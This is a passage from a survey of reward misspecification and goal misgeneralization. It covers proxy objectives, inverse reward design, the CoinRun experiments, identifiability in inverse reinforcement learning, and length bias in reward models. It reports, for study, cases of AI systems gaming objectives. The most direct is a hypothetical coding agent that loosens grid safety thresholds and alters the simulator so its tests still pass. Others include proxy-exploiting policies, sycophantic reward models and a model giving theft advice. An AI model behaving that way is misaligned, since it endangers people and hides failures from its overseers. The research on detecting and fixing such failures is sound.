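### Naming every feature is not enough

An obvious response to omitted features is to list more of them. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the list is complete. The paper defines a *tradeoff proxy* as a proxy that rises with every attribute people care about and may differ from true utility only in how it trades one attribute against another.

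Their result depends on the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no feature can increase unless another decreases. When the possible states are bounded, a tradeoff proxy whose optimization drives true utility down to some level η exists if and only if the frontier contains a state with a true utility of η or less. In one of their examples, a restaurant's AI agent has accurate data on meals served and customer satisfaction, and its proxy rises with both. The proxy can still reach its maximum where satisfaction has been completely sacrificed to the number of meals.

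Neth's example of happiness and beauty can show how small a feature's weight must be before including it is no better than leaving it out. With equal weights, the best state has a true utility of 6.64. A proxy that weights happiness three times as heavily as beauty leads to a state worth 6.23, a small loss. Once the ratio exceeds 19 to 1, the robot reduces beauty to its minimum and true utility drops to 4.25, the same as if beauty were missing from the proxy.

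Cross and colleagues also consider proxies that agree with people's values almost everywhere. In their example, two trains approach a junction, and the agent controls two switches. Its values match the humans' for three of the four settings, but it rates the fourth, which causes a crash, as the best. They prove that in a world with continuous states, such a proxy exists no matter how strict the test is. The proof adds a spike to the proxy at the state people like least, so narrow that almost any sample would miss it.

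These results establish that bad proxies exist, but Cross and colleagues state clearly that the results don't show how likely training is to produce one. The spike in particular doesn't look like something a designer would write or a network would naturally learn, while the restaurant's error is much easier to imagine.

Some older experiments give a rough idea of which errors do harm in practice. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine faulty proxies for four simulated tasks and trained policies of widely differing sizes on them. They sorted the proxies into three types:

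- *Misweighting:* the proxy contains the right considerations with the wrong relative importance, such as too small a penalty for acceleration.
- *Ontological:* the proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same concept, such as average speed in place of commuting time.
- *Scope:* the proxy measures the right quantity over too small an area or period, as when a city monitors only its highways and pushes congestion onto local streets.

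For five of the nine proxies, true reward fell as the policies grew larger, and in four of those five it fell suddenly. The five included one of the four misweighted proxies and four of the five others. That fits the arithmetic above, where a moderate error in the weights did little harm, but nine hand-made examples are not enough to establish a pattern. One of the other three misweighted proxies, for an Atari game, did lower true reward when training went on for longer.

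Pan and colleagues' types of misspecification don't separate omissions from other mistakes. In a simulated epidemic, the true reward balanced health, the economy and political cost, and the proxy left political cost out. They class this as ontological, though it is a plain case of a missing attribute. Larger policies learned to impose restrictions early, before many infections were visible. This kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low, so these policies did do well on the two things the proxy measured. But they did worse on political cost, since strict rules without an obvious emergency are likely to cause unrest.

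Checking in advance that the proxy correlates with the true reward would not have caught most of these cases. Pan and colleagues found a strong positive correlation for most of their proxies, including some that lowered the true reward when optimized.

### Freezing, switching and stopping

A designer who cannot write a complete and correctly weighted list can instead limit how optimization affects the rest of the world. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first consider a robot that keeps every unmentioned attribute unchanged, so that any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. In the recommendation example, however, diversity and well-being are both at 7 and together use 98 of the 100 units of budget. Revenue and engagement already use the other two, so the system cannot improve anything while the unmentioned attributes are frozen. The robot also has to avoid disturbing a large set of unlisted things,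 which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit is difficult.

Their other proposal is to change the proxy during optimization. They define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the true utility it adds per unit of budget. For the recommendation system this is 1/(2s), where s is the attribute's current value. It starts at 0.5 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the company's proxy includes the right two attributes. When all four attributes equal 5, their sensitivities are all 0.1 and the company should stop. A proxy built on the most sensitive attributes guarantees improvement until that point, provided the robot doesn't waste resources and the person can intervene often enough.

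Neth objects that a company able to calculate those sensitivities would already be measuring diversity and well-being, which it left out because it couldn't measure them. Neth suggests stopping when things start getting worse and then looking for a better proxy. This is less demanding because it requires knowing only the direction in which true utility is moving. Even that can be hard to know, because the effects may arrive late or have other causes.

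In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) also argue for limits on optimization, by asking how much information a safe objective must contain. One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its proxy objective counts outages and checks that the code passes simulation tests. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer could patch either loophole after finding it, but there are too many possible loopholes to list beforehand.

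In the simplest version of their model, each outcome is either safe or unsafe, independently of the others, and an agent can reach any given outcome with probability p. To end up in a safe outcome a fraction v of the time, when only a fraction q of outcomes are safe, the objective must contain at least

(1/p) · [v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))]

bits of information about the true reward. The part in brackets grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/p is there because the best outcomes on the designer's list may be unreachable, so the list needs alternatives.

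Marklund and colleagues conclude that the amount of information needed is prohibitive. For their coding agent, they suggest terabytes for each outcome and perhaps millions or billions of outcomes. Their conclusion depends heavily on how rare safe outcomes are. If one in a hundred were safe, the designer wanted safety half the time and p were one in a million, the formula would give about 2.3 million bits. A comparison between two given responses supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 million comparisons, which is many but not an absurd number.

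The independence assumption also matters, because it means that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about similar ones. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share the same reward and argue that the requirement stays just as large, but they assume that an agent can reach either all the outcomes in a group or none. The requirement would shrink if the agent could often reach at least one outcome in a large group. The theorem helps explain why lists of exceptions end up incomplete, but I wouldn't rely on the size of its numbers.

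More encouragingly, Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, some proxy combined with a suitably limited amount of optimization does better than an uninformed choice, however little information the designer can supply. In the recommendation system example, stopping when the proxy reached 10 would have given the best possible outcome, but the designer could not have identified that stopping point from the proxy alone.

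### Treating an omission as weak evidence

So far the robot has taken the objective literally. Inverse reward design, the method that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, instead treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. Its central assumption is that designers tend to choose proxies that lead to good behaviour in the environments they had in mind. If w* stands for the true reward and w̃ for the proxy, then

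P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β · average true reward earned in training by a robot that follows w̃)

where β measures how good the designer is at choosing proxies. Bayes' rule then turns this around, giving the probability of each possible true reward once the robot has seen the proxy.

The engineer whose robot drove into lava had expected only grass and dirt. Suppose her training yard has a four-step route over the grass and a six-step route along the dirt, and the robot loses one point per step. She either doesn't mind the robot crossing the grass or thinks it should lose four points for doing so. Her proxy can penalize grass, which sends the robot along the dirt, or leave grass out, which sends it over the grass. With β set to 1, she leaves grass out with a probability of 88% if she doesn't mind and 12% if she does. If the robot starts with a 50% estimate that she doesn't mind, a proxy without grass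 raises that estimate to 88%.

The yard contains no lava, so a proxy that penalizes lava and one that omits it produce identical behaviour there. An engineer who wants the robot to avoid lava is therefore as likely to leave it out as one who doesn't care, and the robot's odds on whether lava matters stay even. Leaving out grass, by contrast, was informative because the engineer had a reason to mention it if it mattered. A hard mask treats the two omissions alike by fixing both weights at zero.

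The robot still has to act despite this uncertainty. Suppose that each step has a reward of −1, and that in the real world the direct route takes six steps and crosses lava, while a detour takes eight. The robot considers lava weights of −10, 0 and +10 equally likely. These average to zero, so a robot that maximizes expected reward scores the direct route −6 and the detour −8, and crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst of several reward functions drawn from its estimates. The direct route then scores −16 and the detour still scores −8, so the robot takes the detour.

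"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method in a simulated grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and about 5% of each test map was lava. In the easier version, the robot had an input that identified lava, although the designer had never used it. In the harder version, it had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements per square whose typical values differed between types of terrain. In both versions, the robot that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than one that followed the designer's reward literally. Both robots did worse when the designer's reward relied on a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as the target. The robot that used inverse reward design had a harder inference to make, because it was looking for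 a reward that is a weighted sum of the raw measurements, but the behaviour it had to match came from planning on the classifier's labels, which are not such a sum.

The method doesn't cover every omission, because the robot can be cautious about an omitted feature only if its input changes when the feature changes. If a mask has already deleted the laptop's coordinates from that input, the robot can't become uncertain about the laptop.

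Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that caution can also make a robot miss good outcomes, since a robot that avoids unfamiliar terrain will avoid a pot of gold as readily as lava. Planning for the worst case also requires a reference point, because adding a constant to a feature everywhere can change which route has the best worst case, even though it doesn't change which route has the highest expected reward. Of the reference points they tried, the robot's typical behaviour in training worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps. They also note that the method assumes a reward that is a weighted sum of features, has to solve planning problems during the inference, and uses a simple model of designers' mistakes that leaves out systematic ones, such as always forgetting the same thing.

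Later work has mostly tried to gather more evidence. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate proxy for each of several environments, and the robot combines them into one estimate of the true reward. Each proxy has to work in only one environment, and a feature that is missing from one environment may be present in another. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) adds questions in which the designer compares possible rewards.

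Neither helps with lava if no environment contains it. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) has the robot look for such gaps. The robot proposes a new environment in which the designer's current reward might fail, and asks the designer for a reward that works there. The proposals tend to be edge cases, where an omission is most likely to show. But the robot can only propose environments it can generate, so somebody must still have thought of lava as a possible terrain.

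*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) addresses features that first appear after deployment. The robot handles the environments it meets in batches, asks a person questions about each batch, and carries its updated estimates into the next. Until it has learned enough, it plans cautiously, much like the Lavaland robot. It can start asking questions only after the lava has appeared, so its safety on the first encounter still depends on its caution.

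## Irrelevant features that are kept, and goal misgeneralization

A reward can include everything that matters, correctly weighted, and still train a system to pursue something else. This can happen when an irrelevant feature correlates with the intended goal throughout training, as with the brown table in the kitchen.

### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a neural network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only way to earn points is to touch the coin, which gives 10 points and ends the level. The network trained on 100,000 levels with different layouts, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

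When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization to distinguish it from the more familiar failure in which a system stops doing anything useful in a new situation.

"Touch the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" both earn 10 points on every training level. The reward was correct each time, but it didn't favor either rule. Which one the network learns therefore depends on the learning method's *inductive bias*, its tendency to arrive at some solutions rather than others. Langosco and colleagues expect the network to learn whichever goal is easier, and running right doesn't require the agent to recognize a coin. Varying the layouts didn't help, because the coin was always at the right-hand end.

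Even "go to the end" was an inexact description of what the agent had learned. One part of the network chooses moves and another estimates how many points to expect. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. When the researchers let the character pass through the end wall, the estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. Apparently the first part had learned to go right, while the second had learned to give the wall a high value. A designer who looked only at the estimates would have misidentified the feature that determined the agent's moves.

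Looking inside the network on ordinary levels can also mislead. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (2021), an earlier account of the same project, jbkjr and Langosco used published tools that highlight what raises a CoinRun agent's estimate. The tools had appeared to show that the coin raised it on ordinary levels, but once the coin was moved, it generally no longer did.

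### Declaring location irrelevant by moving the coin

A designer can declare the coin's location irrelevant by placing the coin at random in some training levels. Random placement leaves the location visible to the agent, unlike a hard mask, but makes the agent lose points for relying on it. When Langosco and colleagues trained agents with different shares of such levels, a share of just 2% greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further.

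In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with a different training method. They placed the coin at random within the last fifth of each level, and the resulting agent then found coins placed anywhere.

The problem was harder to fix in a maze, where Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. As they widened the area where the cheese could appear, the agent got better at finding it anywhere in the maze, but it kept relying on location until the area was quite large.

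*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a small share of varied levels may not be enough. Suppose perfect play earns 1 point per level, and the two goals call for different behaviour in 2% of levels. An agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere loses at most 0.02 points per level on average, so training that accepts any average score within 0.02 of the best may produce this agent. In the paper's three maze games, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until the share of varied levels reached about 10% in two games and 1% in the third.

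Their remedy is to repeat the levels on which the agent has the most regret, where regret is the gap between the best possible score and the agent's own. An agent that always runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and a lot when it isn't. A program that selects high-regret levels will tend to pick those where the cheese is elsewhere, even if the designer doesn't know that location is the problem. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable will also score within ε of the best on any mix of the available levels.

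The most flexible version of the program worked at every share of separating levels tested, down to one in 100,000, provided it could calculate regret exactly. When it had to estimate the best possible score from the agent's own past scores, it did worse than ordinary training in one game, where the agent rarely reached a high score by chance. The program also can't select a level that is never generated. The method assumes that the reward is correct on the rare levels it finds, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge may not hold.

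### A partner that goes the wrong way

The CoinRun researchers set up the failure deliberately, but Shah and colleagues also describe one in an agent that other researchers had built for a different purpose. The agent moves through a simulated landscape and must visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from episode to episode. It gains reward for visiting the correct next sphere and loses reward for visiting a wrong one. In training, a partner that knew the order sometimes accompanied the agent, then dropped out partway through. The agent learned to follow the partner and remember the route.

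Shah and colleagues then paired the agent with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed this partner too, collecting one penalty after another, and scored far worse than one that moved at random. The trained agent received its past rewards as an input, so it had the information to change course.

Declaring the partner irrelevant would be the wrong response, because the developers wanted the agent to learn from others. The partner's route is not part of the true reward, but it is useful evidence as long as the partner is reliable. The agent's mistake resembles a scope error, though nobody declared anything. Following the partner was a good rule for every partner in training, but the agent also applied it to a partner for which it was a bad rule. The developers suggested training with a wider range of partners so that the agent would learn when to follow.

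Sometimes the situation changes only because the system keeps running. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent collects apples for reward and can pick up shields against monsters. They trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. After it had destroyed the monsters, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced a world without monsters, and they switched to apples once the monsters were gone.

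### Correct feedback and wrong feedback

The feedback was correct in all these examples, whereas a wrong declaration makes the feedback or the objective itself wrong, for example when a mask deletes the laptop's position.

Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two failures by how well the bad behaviour scores on the training reward. An agent that runs past the coin scores nothing, so the reward was right and the agent learned a different goal, whereas a robot that follows a mistaken reward scores well, so the reward is at fault. The practical test is whether further training in the new situation, with the same source of feedback, would correct the behaviour.

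This question also helps with the engineer who forgot lava. She needs a different reward, because hers gives the robot full reward for driving through lava. Training the robot on lava wouldn't help, whereas training on different levels would help the CoinRun designer. From the training feedback alone, her robot's failure looks like goal misgeneralization, because no training path crossed lava and the reward was correct on all of them.

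In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a related pair of results about systems that answer questions. One of their examples is a system that learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. If the training labels contain mistakes that follow a learnable pattern, every fully capable system will learn to predict what the engineer would say, including the mistakes. If the training labels are all correct but the engineer would misjudge some other code, the system may learn either to report its own best judgement or to predict the engineer's. Both strategies get a perfect score in training, and training based only on behaviour can't guarantee that the system learns the first.

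A wrong declaration is likely to produce the learnable kind of mistake. If the engineer is told to ignore memory leaks, the labels will be wrong in the same way every time, and a good learner will pick up the pattern. The theorem assumes a system that finds the best possible strategy, which real systems only approximate, but it captures the main difference between wrong feedback, which pushes a capable system towards the wrong goal, and ambiguous feedback, which only allows the system to adopt that goal.

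### The InstructGPT case

For some systems, it is hard to tell which failure occurred. OpenAI trained the language model InstructGPT on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but when a user asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, the model gave detailed advice.

Shah and colleagues suggest that this training included few harmful questions. If so, "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer unless it would do harm" both fitted nearly all the feedback, and the model learned the simpler rule, which would be an example of goal misgeneralization.

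But Shah and colleagues also point out that InstructGPT's developers had told the people comparing answers to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness during training. Taken strictly, this instruction comes close to declaring harmfulness irrelevant, because harmfulness then matters only when two answers are equally helpful. People following it may have preferred the advice on theft, in which case the feedback was wrong. One of the developers guessed that the feedback on such questions was noisy, with some people preferring the harmful answer and others not, and Shah and colleagues leave the case open.

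Settling it would require knowing how the same people would have compared the advice with a polite refusal. Suppose 60% would have preferred the advice. A standard reward model fitted to their choices would score the advice higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and more questions of this kind would have reinforced the behaviour. If only 40% would have preferred it, the user would still have received the same advice, but the refusal would score higher by the same amount and more such questions would have corrected the behaviour.

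### Evidence from language models

Games still provide the clearest demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, because researchers control every reward and can see which situations occurred in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates goal misspecification from goal misgeneralization much as this section does, and illustrates misgeneralization with an agent that ignores a coin.

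Shah and colleagues produced one clean example without any reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3 by first asking the user for the unknown values. Every example had exactly two unknowns. With one or three unknowns, the model asked the right questions. With none, as in 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before giving the answer, although its instructions were to give the value once it knew all the variables. All ten examples included a question before the answer, and none showed that the model should skip this step when there were no unknowns.

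More recent work has focused on *emergent misalignment*, in which further training on a narrow subject makes a language model behave badly across many subjects. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) groups this with goal misgeneralization as a kind of unintended generalization, but the two only partly overlap. Researchers have produced emergent misalignment with examples of harmful advice, and that feedback is itself wrong if the designer wants a harmless model. They have also produced it with examples of unpopular taste in art and design, which needn't be harmful in themselves. This second case is closer to the CoinRun failure, although "broadly misaligned" is a much vaguer description than "runs to the right".

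For a large language model, it is much harder to show that the feedback was correct, that the model could have done what its designers wanted, and that its behaviour served some other identifiable goal. Shah and colleagues note that they designed many of their examples to demonstrate goal misgeneralization, so the examples are little evidence of how common it is.

### Four ways a declaration can turn out

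In games it is easier to see what a declaration does to the goal that an agent learns.

| Declaration | Training | What the agent learns | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, and the goal is ambiguous | The coin earns points and is always at the end | Run to the end | Put the coin elsewhere in some levels |
| Correct, and it removes the ambiguity | The coin earns points and its location varies | Go to the coin | None needed |
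| Wrong, and it forces the wrong goal | The designer decides that touching the coin makes no difference and gives points for reaching the end | Run to the end | Change the reward |
| Correct, but another cue remains | The target's location varies, but it is always yellow | Go to yellow things | Vary the colour too |

The example of a wrong declaration is hypothetical, and the others come from the experiments. An agent may run past the coin because nobody declared anything or because of a wrong declaration. The behavior looks exactly the same, but the remedies differ. Moving the coin in more levels helps in the first case, where the coin earns the points. In the second, the points come from reaching the end, so every level with the coin elsewhere is further evidence that the coin doesn't matter.

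In a second maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, the target during training was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so location could not mislead the agent, but color still could. When the agent then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time, excluding trials in which it had to pass through the line to reach the gem. In the 2021 version of the experiment, the agent trained on a yellow gem and then almost always chose a yellow star over a red gem. If the designer wanted the agent to seek lines in the first case or gems in the second, it learned the wrong goal, even though the declaration that location was irrelevant was correct and took effect.

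Colour and shape were never separated in training, so the declaration about location did not resolve the ambiguity between them. A designer who varied the colour would still have to consider size, brightness and any other feature that stayed the same. In language model training, the corresponding problem is *bias substitution*, in which correcting for one feature shifts optimization onto another that correlates with it.

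### Why more data of the same kind does not help

Shah and colleagues give an example of an ambiguous goal that is small enough to check by hand. An assistant learns to book flights from Alice's past choices. Her true reward subtracts one point per unit of cost, five per stop and three for flying at night. The assistant searches for weights that reproduce her choices and happens to find +1 for cost, −5 for stops and +2 for night. The table adds a new list of flights that the two rewards rank differently.

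| List | Cost | Stops | Night | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First training list | 7 | 0 | Yes | **−10** | **9** |
| | 4 | 1 | Yes | −12 | 1 |
| | 8 | 1 | No | −13 | 3 |
| Second training list | 8 | 0 | Yes | **−11** | **10** |
| | 5 | 1 | Yes | −13 | 2 |
| | 7 | 1 | No | −12 | 2 |
| New list | 5 | 0 | No | **−5** | 5 |
| | 9 | 0 | Yes | −12 | **11** |

The highest score in each list is in bold. Both rewards pick the only non-stop flight from each training list. They would also agree on any other list with one non-stop flight and prices less than two units apart, so adding more such lists, however many, would not help the assistant tell which reward is correct. A single list with two non-stop flights, a cheap one by day and an expensive one by night, exposes the error.

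Wrongly declaring a feature irrelevant may not resolve the ambiguity either. Suppose the designer decides that flying at night makes no difference to Alice and fixes its weight at zero. If the weight for stops is −5, cost weights of +1 and −1 both still fit her choices. The assistant now ignores one of her real preferences and still can't determine whether she likes paying more.

Inverse reinforcement learning researchers call this a problem of *identifiability*, meaning whether the data could determine the reward even in principle. Skalse and colleagues treat a data source as a function f that turns a reward into observations. If the true reward is R, a learner can end up with any reward R′ for which f(R′) = f(R), however much data it has. They also prove that anything computed from those observations is at least as ambiguous, so further processing of the same data can't recover the missing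 information.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) calculates how much of the reward remains undetermined after observing an agent that acts partly at random but favours better actions. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk unknown values. The probabilities of the actions in each state must add up to one, so even perfect knowledge of the behaviour supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, and n values remain free. In a kitchen with 100 positions and four possible moves, the behaviour supplies 300 numbers for 400 unknowns. Observing the same agent in a second, sufficiently different environment determines the reward except for a constant added everywhere.

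Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate harmless ambiguity, such as a doubling of every reward, from ambiguity that matters. In one of their mazes, an agent always takes the shortest route to a square x. Only x may be rewarding, or a square y on the way may be rewarding too. Moving the walls can show which explanation is right, while more observations in the same maze can't. When x is at least 11 steps away and y at most four, the agent goes to y, which shows that y is rewarding and roughly how rewarding it is relative to x.

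They also simulated mazes of 100 squares, where one square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. A learner that knew an agent's complete behaviour in one maze still misjudged at least one square by more than 5 points on average, even with the best maze and settings they tried. If the experimenter can rearrange the environment freely, the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of squares.

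Designers can rarely rearrange the world so freely, and they often use a learned reward in places where nobody has observed the person. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that under each of the three standard models of how behaviour follows from reward, the remaining ambiguity about the reward can be too great to guarantee good behaviour in an environment that works differently from the training environment. A robot whose learned reward makes it behave correctly in the kitchen where it trained can therefore still behave wrongly in the kitchen next door.

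## Length and style in reward models for language models

When people compare two answers for chatbot training, they tend to pick the more informative one. Giving more information takes more words, so the longer answer is chosen more often than not. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites counts from open preference datasets in which the longer answer was chosen in 56% to 63% of pairs.

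### How a mild preference becomes a strong one

Suppose judges prefer the longer of two answers 60% of the time, and a reward model can distinguish the answers only by length. As in the InstructGPT example, the model will give the majority's choice, here the longer answer, a higher score. A system that picks the higher-scoring answer will then pick the longer one every time, even though the judges preferred it only 60% of the time.

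A reward model can learn to favour formatting from very few examples. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, added pairs with false labels to a dataset of about 72,000 comparisons. In 0.7% of the training pairs, the label favoured a bold version of an answer over the identical plain text, and in 1.4% it favoured a version set out as a list. An ordinary reward model trained on this data preferred bold answers 89% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. The answers in those pairs differed only in formatting, so the model could fit the labels only by rewarding formatting.

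Imbalanced data may not be the whole cause. Li and colleagues also trained an ordinary reward model on a public dataset from the Skywork project, where the chosen texts average 623 tokens (word fragments) and the rejected ones 707. On a separate benchmark, its scores still rose with length (correlation 0.53). They conclude that the standard training objective itself tends to produce a preference for longer answers. But the averages are weak evidence for this, because a minority of very long failures can raise the average length of rejected answers even if the longer answer is usually chosen. In one large part of the dataset, the rejected answers come from a language model without chat training, and the examples printed by Wang and colleagues run on into stray text and invented dialogue.

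*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that a reward based on length alone could reproduce most of the improvement from existing reward models. Many developers therefore declared length and formatting irrelevant and looked for ways to remove their influence.

### Where the declaration is wrong

The declaration is right about padding. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) compares two answers to the question of why leaves change colour in autumn. One is short and correct. The other is long, uses bold type and attributes the colours to an invented "autumn hormone". FsfairX, an open reward model, scored the false answer slightly higher, at −3.031 against −3.047 for the true one.

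But length also carries information. A worked solution is usually longer than a bare number, and a useful answer to a harmless question is usually longer than a refusal. If one answer to "How do I kill an enemy in this video game?" is a single sentence and another is four paragraphs, the short one is quite likely to be a refusal. Sometimes the user also asks for a particular length, such as one sentence or a 1,000-word essay. Declaring that length makes no difference in these cases is a scope error, like ignoring the robot's distance from the stove after someone has turned the stove on.

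A narrower declaration avoids some of these problems. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ask only that, with correctness held fixed, verbosity alone should never make a reward model prefer a wrong answer to a right one. They don't ask for the reward to be neutral about length everywhere.

### Subtracting length from the score

The simplest correction is a length penalty:

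r′(x) = r(x) − α|x|

Here x is a prompt with its answer, and |x| is the answer's length in characters. Huang et al. and Shinoda et al. both tested this length penalty with α = 0.001 per character. A 1,000-word essay of about 6,000 characters loses 6 points, and a 200-word stub loses 1.2. The essay therefore wins only if its score before the penalty is more than 4.8 points higher, even if the user asked for 1,000 words.

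How much an α of 4.8 matters depends on the reward model. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark of answers with known rankings, Fein and colleagues found that the average gap between good and bad answers was 10.7 points for one leading model and 2.8 for another. That α would be a moderate handicap in the first model and would outweigh most real differences in the second.

Calibration sets the size of the correction from the reward model's own scores. Huang and colleagues assume that each score is a sum,

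r(x) = r\*(x) + b(|x|)

where r\* is the underlying reward and b is a bias that depends only on length. They fit a smooth curve r̂ to a large set of scored answers, giving the typical score at each length, and subtract the difference between two points on the curve from the gap between two answers:

corrected gap = r(x₁) − r(x₂) − [r̂(|x₁|) − r̂(|x₂|)]

This method needs no retraining, and it changes a strongly biased model more than a weakly biased one. It raised accuracy on the original RewardBench by an average of 3.11 points across 33 reward models.

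The method depends on explicitly declaring that the expected gap in true quality between two answers is zero, whatever their lengths. Suppose that 100 extra words actually add 0.2 to true quality on average and 0.3 to the bias. The curve then rises by 0.5 per 100 words, and calibration subtracts all of it. Take two answers 300 words apart, where the longer is truly better by 0.5. The original gap is 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 and calibration subtracts 1.5, so the worse answer wins by 0.1. After calibration, a longer answer scores higher only if its advantage in true quality exceeds the average for that difference in length.

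Even so, the length penalty and calibration each raised FsfairX's overall accuracy by roughly three points in Shinoda and colleagues' tests on RewardBench. The penalty raised accuracy from 77.9% to 85.1% on pairs where the better answer was shorter, and lowered it from 95.1% to 93.5% where the better answer was longer. Calibration had similar effects.

### Removing a direction from the activations

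Fein and colleagues work inside the reward model. Before it produces a score, the network represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, h. They collect these lists for verbose and concise correct answers to the same questions, subtract the average for concise answers from the average for verbose ones, and scale the result to length one. This gives a direction p that stands for verbosity. They then remove it:

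h′ = h − α(p·h)p

with α = 1 for length. If the final score is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, with weights w, then the score changes by −(p·h)(w·p). The second factor measures how the model uses verbosity. It is positive if the model rewards verbosity, in which case projection lowers the scores of verbose answers, and negative if the model punishes it, in which case projection raises them. A length penalty can only lower them.

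The method assumes that p contains nothing worth keeping. This is plausible for maths answers rewritten at greater length, because the content stays the same. It is harder to defend for open-ended answers, and Fein and colleagues built a separate direction from general-purpose prompts when they tested the method on such answers.

The same technique did badly on agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues added a suggested answer to each question and used projection to remove the direction that separates agreeing from disagreeing. On one collection of tasks, a leading model endorsed the user's wrong answer on 36.5% of the questions it could otherwise get right, and projection reduced this to 16%. But on questions the model got wrong on its own, projection also reduced how often it accepted the user's correct answer, from 57% to 16.8%. A user's opinion is evidence, and the projection removed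 that useful information along with the flattery.

The correction had more mixed results for hedging. Before it, one leading model scored "The answer is 12" higher than "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 12" in essentially every multiple-choice maths question, whether or not it ranked the answers correctly. Afterwards, it scored the direct version higher 60% of the time when its ranking was right and 51% of the time when its ranking was wrong. Its preference for directness now depends a little on whether its ranking is right, but it also lost much of its proper preference for direct answers that are correct.

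### Penalizing dependence during training

Other corrections change how the reward model learns. Li and colleagues call theirs DIR. It maximizes

I(preference; prompt and answers) − λ · I(preference; b)

where b records which of the two answers is longer and I is *mutual information*, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another:

I(u; v) = average of log[p(u, v) / (p(u)p(v))]

Mutual information is zero only if the two quantities are independent. Because the exact value is hard to compute, Li and colleagues train a small classifier to predict b from the difference between the network's representations of the two answers. They train the reward model to make those predictions uninformative. Unlike a penalty on ordinary correlation, this also covers nonlinear relationships.

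Independence from length is still a strict requirement. If the longer answer is truly better in 60% of pairs, a perfect reward model's preferences carry about 0.03 bits of information about which answer is longer. At 90%, they carry 0.53 bits. The penalty counts against a perfect model in both cases, and much more heavily in the second.

*Beyond Reward Hacking* compares two versions of the independence requirement. Both sort answers into bins by length and penalize differences between the reward distributions in different bins:

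penalty = λ · Σ MMD(Pₘ(r), Pₙ(r)), summed over pairs of bins m and n

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions are. The *unconditional* penalty applies to all answers together, while the *conditional* penalty applies separately to the answers judges chose and the ones they rejected.

Suppose there are 100 pairs of answers and the longer answer is truly better in 60 of them. A perfect reward gives each better answer 1 and each worse answer 0. The longer answers then average 0.6 and the shorter ones 0.4, so the unconditional version penalizes this reward even though it doesn't depend on length. The conditional version compares long and short answers separately within the chosen and rejected groups. All chosen answers score 1 and all rejected answers score 0, so the penalty is zero.

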